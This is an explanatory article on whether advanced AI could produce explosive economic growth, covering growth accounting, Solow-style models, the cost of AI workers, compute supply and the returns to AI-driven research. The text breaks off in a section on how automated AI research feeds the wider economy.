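# Economic growth from advanced AI: the models, the funding of compute and the evidence

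## How economists account for growth

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown about 2 percent a year for well over a century. AI that can do most human work might change that pace, but informed people disagree widely about how much. The research group Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20 percent a year, while the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years (Harford 2025, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent, which Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. Much of this disagreement comes from a few assumptions about how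 inputs turn into output, which economists state using a small set of tools.

### Output, levels and growth rates

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. All figures here are adjusted for inflation, so a rise in prices alone does not count as growth. Gross world product is the sum of every country's GDP. Dividing GDP by population gives GDP per person, the usual rough measure of living standards.

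Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts US GDP per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. Growth averaged 2.06 percent a year from 1900 to 1950 and 2.16 percent from 1950 to 2007. It varied more over shorter periods, averaging 2.5 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 1.8 percent from 1973 to 1995. Economists often use the United States to represent the "frontier", meaning the richest countries of a given period. Poorer countries can grow faster for a while by adopting what frontier countries already have, as China did at rates of up to 10 percent, so their growth is weaker evidence of how fast the frontier itself advances.

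Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived during those 150 years. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), says that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy. They may have been needed to keep the rate at 2 percent. This record is the main reason to doubt that AI will be different, but in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

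Because growth compounds, small differences in growth rates become large differences in income. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. If income multiplies by G over T years, the yearly growth rate is G^(1/T) − 1. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would bring income to a hundred times its starting level.

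| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 15 years | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 7% | 10 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,600 |

These rates are averages, so if growth starts below them, it must later exceed them. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent over the next ten for income to double in 15 years, and nearly 25 percent for income to reach ten times its starting level.

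### The production function

A production function is an equation that gives the output an economy can make from the inputs it has. The most common version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output. K is capital, which includes machines, buildings, vehicles, software and compute (the chips, servers and data centres that train and run AI models). L is labour, the work that people do. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or how much output the economy gets from a given amount of capital and labour. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the relative weight of capital.

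Doubling both K and L in this equation doubles Y, a property economists call constant returns to scale. The usual replication argument for it is that a second copy of every factory, staffed by a second copy of every worker, should double output.

The exponent α can also be checked against national accounts, because it describes how income is divided between capital and workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains that in a competitive market a firm pays for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output, since a rival would outbid a firm that paid less. Under the Cobb-Douglas equation, capital then earns the fraction α of all income (the capital share) and workers earn 1 − α (the labour share). *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses 0.7 as the exponent on labour, which leaves 0.3 for capital. The worked examples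 below use the same numbers.

### Growth accounting and TFP

The production function also gives a way to divide past growth among its sources. For small changes it implies that

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour, but they cannot measure A directly, so they calculate its growth as the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Economists call this method growth accounting. Robert Solow, an American economist, made it famous in 1957.

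The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that the output of private businesses outside farming grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, while capital grew by 2.7 percent and labour by 1.1 percent. The bureau weights each input by its share of total costs, which gives combined input growth of 1.7 percent. The remainder is TFP growth, which was 0.8 percent after rounding. The same method works for output per hour of work, which grew by 2.0 percent a year from 1987 to 2025. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points, changes in the make-up of the workforce (chiefly its age and education) 0.3 points, and TFP 0.9 points. These contributions add up to slightly more than 2.0 because of rounding.

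Since TFP is a remainder, it contains everything that the measured inputs leave out, including new technology, better management, the movement of workers and money to more productive firms, and measurement errors. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956. Jones notes that the slowdown in US productivity after 1973, which nobody has convincingly explained, shows up entirely in this remainder.

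The method also affects where AI appears in the statistics. The bureau counts computers as equipment and software as intellectual property, both forms of capital. A company that fills a data centre with servers therefore raises K. TFP rises only if output grows by more than the added capital and labour account for, so an investment boom can raise GDP for years without raising TFP.

### Why more machines are not enough

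When the number of machines increases but the workforce and technology stay the same, each extra machine adds less to output than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives the example of making more and more good laptops and distributing them around the world. At first people get more done, but eventually extra laptops make no difference because no one is left to use them. With α at 0.3, doubling the machines raises output by 23 percent, and doubling output takes ten times as many machines.

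Solow's growth model, which he published in 1956, adds a rule for how capital builds up. People save a constant share s of output and invest it, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out every year. The capital stock therefore changes each year by

sY − δK

When capital is scarce, investment more than replaces what wears out, so the capital stock grows. But each additional machine adds less output than the one before, and so less new saving, while it wears out just as fast. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and both capital and output stop growing.

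More saving raises the level at which output stops growing, but growth still stops. If a country permanently doubled its saving rate, output in this example would grow faster than normal for a time, then level off about 35 percent higher than it otherwise would have.

Lasting growth in output per person has to come from growth in A. If A grows by 1 percent a year, output per person in the Solow model eventually grows by 1/(1 − α) percent a year, or about 1.4 percent with α at 0.3. The extra 0.4 percentage points come from capital, because better technology raises output and part of the increase is saved and invested in more machines.

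This indirect effect partly explains why published figures seem to conflict. In the bureau's accounts, TFP makes up less than half of the growth in output per hour since 1987. Jones attributes 80 percent of that growth to TFP for 1948 to 2013, or 2.0 of 2.5 percentage points a year. The periods differ, but Jones also credits TFP with the machines that an economy accumulates because its technology has improved, and counts capital separately only where it has grown faster than output. Measured this way, capital contributed 0.1 points a year. Jones's method is more useful for studying what sustains growth over decades, and its result agrees with Solow's conclusion.

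A new idea, unlike a new machine, can raise the output of any number of workers at once, because using an idea does not use it up. Economists call this property non-rivalry, and Paul Romer built a theory of growth on it in 1990. In Davidson's illustration, one factory's use of a new solar panel design does not stop another factory from using it, whereas a machine or a worker can only be in one place at a time. Solow's model assumes that A grows at a steady rate. Economists have since tried to explain that rate, mostly through the number of people doing research.

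How much diminishing returns limit growth depends on how well machines can substitute for people. Trammell and Korinek describe three cases. In the Cobb-Douglas case, growth from capital alone fades towards zero. If machines are poorer substitutes than that, output approaches a ceiling set by the amount of labour, however much capital the economy adds. If they are sufficiently better substitutes, saving alone can keep output growing forever. The estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite suggest that machines in present-day economies are poorer substitutes than in the Cobb-Douglas case, but those estimates describe machines that needed people to run them.

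### Accumulable inputs

An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of the input. Capital is accumulable because part of output goes into new machines. The human workforce today is not, because richer countries do not have more children. Land is not accumulable either. An accumulable input creates a loop in which output pays for more of the input, which then produces more output. Whether growth dies away, holds steady or speeds up depends on the strength of that loop.

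A simple model makes the three cases easy to compare. Let X be the combined quantity of all inputs that can be accumulated, and suppose output is proportional to X^c. If people invest a constant share of output in more X, and X doesn't wear out, then the growth rate of X is proportional to X^(c−1).

- **Decreasing returns (c below 1).** Doubling the accumulable inputs less than doubles output. The growth rate falls as the economy gets larger and tends to zero. Solow's economy with a fixed workforce and fixed technology belongs here, with c equal to α. At c = 0.3, each doubling of capital cuts its growth rate by 38 percent.
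- **Constant returns (c equal to 1).** Doubling the inputs doubles output, and the growth rate never changes. The standard example is an economy without labour in which Y = AK. Trammell and Korinek show that it grows at the rate sA, the saving rate multiplied by the output from each unit of capital.
- **Increasing returns (c above 1).** Doubling the inputs more than doubles output, and the growth rate keeps rising. At c = 1.3, each doubling of X takes about 19 percent less time than the one before.

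Returns to scale are increasing when technology can be accumulated too. Capital and labour together have constant returns by the replication argument, since copying every factory and its workforce doubles output. If output also leads to more ideas, doubling everything gives twice as many factories, each more productive than before.

Davidson argues that the world economy had a feedback loop for most of its history. More output meant more food and so more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Growth did speed up over those millennia. Then, from about 1880, birth rates in the industrial countries fell even though incomes were rising. More output no longer led to more people, so population was no longer accumulable, and growth at the frontier settled at a steady 2 percent.

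The evidence for this account is suggestive at best. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that they ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE. Chance alone would produce a perfect match only once in 120 times, but five regions is a small sample. Davidson acknowledges that most research on very long-run growth describes a single jump around the Industrial Revolution rather than a smooth acceleration, and that the ancient data are too uncertain to settle the matter. The case for increasing returns in a future economy rests on replication and the non-rivalry of ideas as well as on this history.

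### What "explosive growth" means

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when gross world product in a year exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes growth that only recovers from a collapse. They mean output as statistical agencies measure it. Davidson also uses a threshold of 30 percent annual growth, roughly ten times the world economy's present rate.

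Explosive growth is defined by its speed, so an economy can meet the definition without accelerating. With constant returns, growth could stay at 30 percent a year. But constant returns do not guarantee growth that fast. The US capital stock is worth about three years of output. If output were proportional to capital (Y = AK) at that ratio, the economy would have to save 90 percent of its output to grow by 30 percent a year, even before replacing worn-out capital. Explosive growth with constant returns therefore requires capital that produces far more for its cost than today's does.

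Growth can accelerate without becoming explosive, and it has done so before. According to Davidson's figures, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 percent to 0.3 percent a year, and a few hundred more to reach 3 percent.

In some models, the growth rate rises without limit. Output can still be finite on every date, as it would be if the rate increased by one percentage point every year. But with increasing returns in the stripped-down model above, each doubling of output takes a fixed fraction less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. At c = 1.3, if the first doubling took 20 years, output would become infinite after about 107 years.

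Critics reject models that predict infinite output because no real economy can produce it. Davidson replies that every model applies only within some range and that these would fail before output became infinite, for instance when the economy reached physical limits. The reply is fair, but neither it nor the models' equations show whether those limits would appear before growth reached 30 percent or long afterwards.

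## What happens when machines can do the work of people

In Solow's model, growth from investment fades because the economy keeps adding machines to a fixed number of workers. AI that could do any job would change this, because companies could add labour by using some of their output to buy chips, servers and robots. *Explosive Growth from AI* (Epoch AI) identifies labour as probably the only key input that cannot easily grow along with the economy. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes AI workers as "labour-like in production but capital-like in accumulation", meaning that they do the work of people but investment can produce more of them. In principle, being able to expand labour this way is enough for lasting growth, even without other advances in technology.

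### Why the return to capital stops falling

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, divides capital into two kinds. Ordinary capital, Kc, is the buildings, tools and machines that workers use. AI capital, Kℓ, does work that people would otherwise do. Output is

Y = A Kc^α (L + γKℓ)^(1−α)

L is the human workforce, and γ is the number of workers that one unit of AI capital can replace. An "AI worker", the equipment that does one person's job, therefore costs 1/γ. The equation assumes that AI can do everything a worker can, so it adds human and AI labour together.

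While capital is scarce, nobody builds AI workers. Tools for the existing workforce add more to output, so Kℓ is zero and the economy behaves like Solow's. As tools accumulate, each additional one adds less, while an additional worker adds more. Eventually a dollar spent on AI workers adds as much as a dollar spent on tools, which happens when

Kc / (L + γKℓ) = α / ((1 − α)γ)

If α is 0.3, AI workers become worth building once ordinary capital per worker reaches 0.43 times the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock in 2019 at $70 trillion and employment at 180 million, or about $390,000 of capital per worker. On those figures, companies would start building AI workers if each cost less than about $900,000 and lasted as long as ordinary capital. If AI equipment lost 30 percent of its value each year instead of 5 percent, the cost would have to be below about $230,000.

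From then on, the most productive way to divide each new dollar of capital is to put 30 cents into tools and 70 cents into AI workers. Every new AI worker then has the same tools as the one before, so its contribution to output does not shrink. The return to capital is

r = αA((1 − α)γ/α)^(1−α)

The return stays flat as capital accumulates because this formula does not include the size of the capital stock. Caballero assumes that this lasts only until AI reaches a limit set by data, compute or companies' ability to organise its use, after which diminishing returns resume.

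Trammell and Korinek use the same production function and point out that AI workers do not have to become cheaper for this to happen. Ordinary technological progress raises wages, so if machines that can do all work are possible at any price, companies will eventually find them worth building. We can infer little from their argument about when that will be.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models how machines might come to replace labour. In the model, capital can take over more tasks as data accumulates. Data or capital alone produces only limited growth, but each makes the other more useful, and together they bring the economy close to one without labour.

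### How fast an economy of machines grows

Once companies are building AI workers, the production function simplifies to

Y = r(K + L/γ)

K is total capital, and the human workforce counts for as much as a fixed amount of capital, L/γ. As K grows, that fixed amount matters less and less, and output approaches Y = aK, where a is the flat return r. With s as the saving rate and δ as the rate of depreciation, as before, the economy's growth rate approaches

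g = s·a − δ

Under this formula, growth can still be slow. In Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the US capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output. If a fully automated economy had the same ratio, a would be 1/3.5, or 0.29. With a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the economy would grow only about 2 percent a year, roughly as fast as rich countries do now.

Growth of 30 percent at the same saving rate requires *a*, output per unit of capital, to be 1.4, so the capital stock would be worth about 0.7 years of output. If people saved half of output, a capital-to-output ratio of about 1.4 would be enough. Because machines earn all the income in the limiting case, this ratio is also the number of years a machine takes to earn back its cost before depreciation. Explosive growth at ordinary saving rates therefore requires machines that pay for themselves in about eight months.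 Capital now earns around 30 percent of US output, so it takes closer to 12 years to earn back its cost.

Depreciation of 5 percent may be too low for an economy that runs on chips, which wear out or become outdated quickly. Caballero treats faster obsolescence as equivalent to higher depreciation. Suppose AI capital loses 30 percent of its value a year and ordinary capital loses 5 percent. If AI capital is 70 percent of the total, average depreciation is 22.5 percent. Growth of 30 percent then requires a capital-output ratio below 0.5, or about 0.95 if people save half of output.

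| Capital-output ratio | Cost of an AI worker | Growth, saving 25%, depreciation 5% | Growth, saving 50%, depreciation 5% | Growth, saving 25%, depreciation 22.5% | Growth, saving 50%, depreciation 22.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | $160,000 | 2% | 9% | none | none |
| 1.4 | $44,000 | 13% | 31% | none | 13% |
| 0.7 | $16,000 | 31% | 66% | 13% | 49% |

The costs in the table come from combining the equation for r with Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the US economy. "None" means saving does not cover depreciation, so capital accumulation alone cannot keep the economy growing. Under full automation, a fixed workforce no longer limits growth, but the speed of growth depends on how quickly machines earn back their cost.

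The calculation also assumes that AI can do the work of making AI workers. Trammell and Korinek discuss a model by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots can replace people in making ordinary goods but robot factories still need human labour. Output can then rise to a higher ceiling but no further. Growth continues only if robots can build more robots than they use up in the process. A machine that can do most jobs is therefore worth much less for long-run growth if it cannot also do the jobs in its own supply chain.

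### What an AI worker might cost

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost from the amount of computing the human brain does. Their central figure is 10^15 operations a second, from a 2020 report by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith. Chips with that capacity cost about $15,000 at the prices they considered. Ignoring depreciation, they find that a saving rate of 20 percent would produce growth of 30 percent a year, with no improvement in technology after AI reaches human level. With depreciation of about 30 percent, the same growth would require a saving rate of 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

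The $15,000 figure is the cost of one year of computing, with the price of the chip and its electricity spread over three years. The growth equation requires the purchase price of the equipment, and at the same prices the chips for one AI worker would cost about $19,000. The difference is small, but if the chips last only three years, their depreciation is too large to ignore.

The estimate of how much computing the brain does matters far more. Carlsmith's higher figure is ten times the central one, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that it would make explosive growth unlikely at those prices. An AI worker would then cost $150,000, and with 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, growth would be less than 3 percent. Their main calculation also leaves out the cost of robots, though they mention $100,000 for an industrial welding robot. If every AI worker needed one, growth would be about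 4 percent with the central estimate.

Falling computing prices work in the other direction. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of a given amount of computing halves about every two and a half years. At that rate, the price would fall tenfold in a little over eight years, enough to move the economy from the top row of the table to the bottom if computing were the only cost. AI software could also become more efficient than the brain. Developers can also copy their best system as often as they like, whereas employers have to hire people of varying ability.

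These results depend heavily on the supply of chips. Suppose US investors spent a quarter of output, or $5 trillion, on AI workers at $15,000 each. In one year, they would add about 330 million AI workers to a human workforce of 180 million, and output would roughly double. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the world's stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run only about 10 million AI workers, even with software as efficient as the brain. That stock has doubled about every ten months for six years, and at that pace it would need four more years to support 330 million. Ordering enough chips for that many AI workers at once would raise chip prices sharply, an effect that Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge they leave out.

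### What can make growth accelerate

In the model so far, growth settles at a constant rate. It accelerates if each generation of machines is more productive than the last, because a then rises along with the capital stock. Trammell and Korinek interpret a as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, so the number of machines grows faster as machines improve. They illustrate this with a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the cost of effective capital halves every two years. In Hanson's model, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before companies start using robots as workers and by 45 percent a year afterwards.

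AI workers may also improve technology by doing research. Every input could then be accumulated, and the economy would have increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their main argument. Trammell and Korinek emphasize production instead, concluding that automating it would greatly raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that rapid automation could cause a temporary surge in growth even if the long-run rate did not change. If automation raised output tenfold over eight years, growth would average 33 percent a year, compared with 8 percent if the same increase took 30 years. They consider this argument weaker than the others because it depends on how quickly companies adopt AI and on having enough computing power to run it. The surge could occur even if people kept some tasks, but its size would then depend on how essential those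 tasks were.

Trammell and Korinek see no sign of such an acceleration in the data. Machines and workers still complement each other, growth is not rising, and the supply chains for robots and computer equipment show little evidence of machines starting to drive their own growth. They add that if automated research set off the acceleration, economic statistics might show almost no sign of it beforehand.

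### Does the result rest on a knife-edge?

Capital alone can produce steady growth only if returns to capital are constant, meaning that the exponent on capital is exactly 1. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from a US think tank, makes this a central objection to forecasts of explosive growth. It argues that economists should treat Y = aK as a toy model.

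The objection is correct about the very long run, but it has much less force over a few decades if the exponent is close to 1. With an exponent of 0.95, output per unit of capital would have fallen by only 21 percent by the time output had grown a hundredfold, and growth that began near 30 percent would still be above 20 percent. With an exponent of 0.8, output per unit of capital would fall by 68 percent over the same expansion.

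Erdil and Besiroglu reply that better technology can make up for diminishing returns to capital. Using an estimate of how research effort has raised US productivity, they calculate that growth would accelerate if the exponent on the other accumulable inputs were above 0.68. The essay argues that the return to research will not stay at its past level and, without a major breakthrough, will drift towards zero. Nobody has evidence from an automated economy that could settle this. But the workforce calculation above does not depend on research, so a low return would rule out acceleration but not fast growth.

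The Foundation for American Innovation essay also cites Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrants keeps the value of an extra worker low. In the model, though, output per worker does not fall, because investors add tools in proportion to AI workers. But human wages stop rising, since employers will not pay a person more than it costs to rent a machine that does the same job.

Another worry in the essay is that production would outrun what people want to buy. At the saving rates in the table, people would consume between half and three-quarters of a rapidly growing output. Erdil and Besiroglu think consumption has a lot of room to grow, because raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply its GDP many times over. They concede that increasing each person's consumption may be harder than increasing the number of consumers, especially if AI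 does not also speed up research.

### Land, energy and regulation

Even when machines replace labour, production still needs inputs that investment cannot easily increase. Trammell and Korinek add land to the model as a fixed input that earns 5 percent of income, their upper estimate for natural resources today. Land stops growth from accelerating without limit, and growth then needs continuing technological progress, as in Solow's model. But capital amplifies that progress much more. Each percentage point of TFP growth eventually supports 20 points of output growth, compared with about 1.5 points without automation, when capital earns a third of income.

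This result assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce land, so that land's share of income stays at 5 percent. If they can't, landowners' share would rise towards 100 percent and land would cap output. Erdil and Besiroglu think output could grow about a hundredfold before reaching such a limit, even without more efficient use of land or energy. Buildings and other development cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and by their figures the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. At 30 percent a year, hundredfold growth would take about 18 years.

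These figures measure how much land and energy exist, not how fast people can build power stations, transmission lines and chip factories. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that construction delays would reduce growth without changing their overall conclusion. But their formula implies that a typical delay of three years would cut 30 percent growth to about 19 percent, which is below their threshold for explosive growth. The fastest precedent they cite is China, which sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15 percent. They suggest that AI could help people build faster, and put the chance that shortages of land, energy or capital would prevent explosive growth at 10 to 33 percent.

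Erdil and Besiroglu give the same range for regulation. Governments could restrict large training runs, limit the data that developers may use, or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. They expect such rules to delay AI's effects more than prevent them, because the gains would be enormous and countries would fear falling behind their rivals. They cite England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and textile machines from leaving the country. Smugglers took them abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

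The example is better evidence about keeping a technology from foreigners than about limiting its use at home. A government can require a human doctor's signature in its own hospitals without stopping AI from spreading across borders. Still, slowing the world economy this way would take similar rules in most large countries for decades. Taking all the objections together, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50% if AI becomes able to do nearly all work. That figure is their own judgement, since none of the models produces a probability.

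## What happens when AI speeds up research

If machines do all the work of producing goods, growth can be fast, but it settles at a constant rate. The rate keeps rising only if technology also improves faster as the economy gets bigger. That depends on how much progress extra research brings and whether AI can do the research.

### How research produces ideas

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

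dA/dt = ν R^λ A^φ

A is the stock of ideas. It can stand for TFP or the quality of a single technology, such as computer chips. dA/dt is the amount research adds to that stock per year, R is the amount of research, and ν only sets the units.

The exponent λ describes how the pace of research depends on the number of people doing it at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they make less than twice as much because some of them duplicate each other's work.

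The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive φ means old ideas help researchers find new ones, as computers have helped biologists. A negative φ means earlier researchers have found the easy ideas, so the same effort now produces fewer new ones.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, ν R^λ A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Keeping growth constant takes more research every year, and in that case

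growth of A = λ/(1−φ) × growth of R

The fraction λ/(1−φ) is the return to research. It gives the number of times A eventually doubles for each doubling of R.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated this return in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing US productivity growth with the research effort behind it. They found that the growth each researcher produces has halved about every 13 years. Chips show the same pattern. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to need 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

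For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1−φ is 3.1, assuming λ is 1. The return to research is then 1/3.1, or 0.32, so permanently doubling research would eventually raise TFP by 25 percent and no further. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) convert the estimate to a slightly different measure of ideas and get a return of 0.35 and a gain of 27 percent.

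With returns this low, steady growth has depended on a growing number of researchers. TFP growth of 1 percent a year requires research effort to grow by about 3.1 percent a year. Research effort cannot grow faster than the population forever. If it grew only as fast as the US labour force, at about 0.3 percent a year, TFP growth would eventually fall to about 0.1 percent a year.

### When AI does the research

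Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the case in which AI does all the research on AI. Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given quantity of chips. The amount of research labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, R = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = ν C^λ A^(λ+φ)

The exponent on A has risen by λ, because every gain in efficiency now also adds researchers. With compute held fixed, growth in A speeds up if λ + φ is greater than 1 or, equivalently, if the return to research, λ/(1−φ), is greater than 1.

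Suppose λ is 1 and the return is 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first took a year, efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years. With a return of 0.83, each doubling would take 15 percent longer than the last, so progress would keep slowing.

A return of 0.32 is far too low to pass this test, but it describes the whole economy, and returns to computing research have been much higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a new estimate for AI software to several earlier ones. The table compares them with the results for the US economy and for chips. The chip figure comes from Bloom and colleagues' data, in which chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent.

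| Technology | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | 0.32 | |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI software, mainly the cost of running it | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer chips | about 5 | |

Most of the software estimates are a little above 1, but nearly all their ranges include values below 1. So we cannot tell from this evidence whether AI research done by AI would speed up or taper off if compute stopped growing.

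Ord's equation also treats improvement as continuous. In practice, developers have to finish each improved system before it can help develop the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and proves that growth cannot become infinite unless it shrinks towards zero.

In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over chip research when computing speeds are doubling every two years. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If doubling times keep halving, speed becomes infinite after four years. But if engineers needed at least six months to bring out a new generation of chips, the doubling time would stop falling at six months, and speed would only quadruple every year from then on.

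Ord thinks minimum generation times are very likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, and improving how developers train a model takes months. Some changes to the software around a model take seconds, but their gains would soon run out. Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would speed up while AI took over from human researchers, continue for a while at a high constant rate, and then slow as it approached some ceiling. A minimum generation time rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but it allows very fast progress.

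### More researchers or better ones

In this model, making AI more efficient only increases the number of copies of the same researcher. Ord points out that the model therefore describes an explosion of efficiency, or labour, rather than intelligence. Developers could also make each copy smarter, so Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound.

Tadepalli objects that having more researchers cannot always make up for lower ability. If it could, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does with each unit of compute on those tasks.

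Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do hold research back. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more and more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return, the 1.07 in the table, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at AI companies. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli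 calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that AI could not do before. Tadepalli then removes the part of this progress that came from more compute, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

Both returns exceed 1, though the one for efficiency is only barely above it. In simulations that vary the inputs across the published evidence, both conditions hold 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and that better data on efficiency alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty.

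The capability estimate assumes that whether AI can do a task depends on how long the task takes a person. METR's 96 tasks are mostly software work, but research also involves choosing what to work on, and AI may not improve at that in the same way. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If ideas are useless until somebody tests them, extra AI researchers sharing the same chips would add little. Attempts to measure how far research labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute have been inconclusive.

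### How strong the loop is now

Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress would eventually lead. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop at present, while people still do much of the work. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop can sustain its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

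- the return to research;
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more unit of AI capability;
- the gain in capability from a proportional improvement in algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, and set the third number at 6.5. A one-point gain on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent (1/6.5).

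There is little evidence on how much each point adds to productivity. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points by which the company's models had improved since early 2025, which gives about 9 percent a point. They think the engineers' estimate is too high, so the true gain per point may be lower. They also think it has been rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

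This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues mention one estimate of tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, less than the 9 percent they calculate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inputs have been growing faster than the estimate assumes, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

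Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up economic growth. Better algorithms add to output only if they make AI more useful for work that people pay for and businesses then use it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Narrow abilities could accelerate on their own, because computers can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster or predicts text better. Much other work can't be checked this way, and AI may lack the data to learn it. In that case, each improvement in algorithms would add less and less to broad abilities, and GDP growth might not accelerate.

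### From AI research to the whole economy

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise a model in which the gains do spread. They set it out in full in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In the model, several kinds of research feed into one another, forming an innovation network. Better algorithms and chips increase the supply of AI labour, which can then work on algorithms, chips, other technology or the production of goods.

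This creates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI labour does research that leads to more AI labour. In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more compute. The loops reinforce each other because cheaper, better chips let each dollar of investment buy more compute.

Automating even a minority of research tasks helps offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If AI does a share f of the tasks, the exponent on A in Ord's equation rises from φ to φ + λf.

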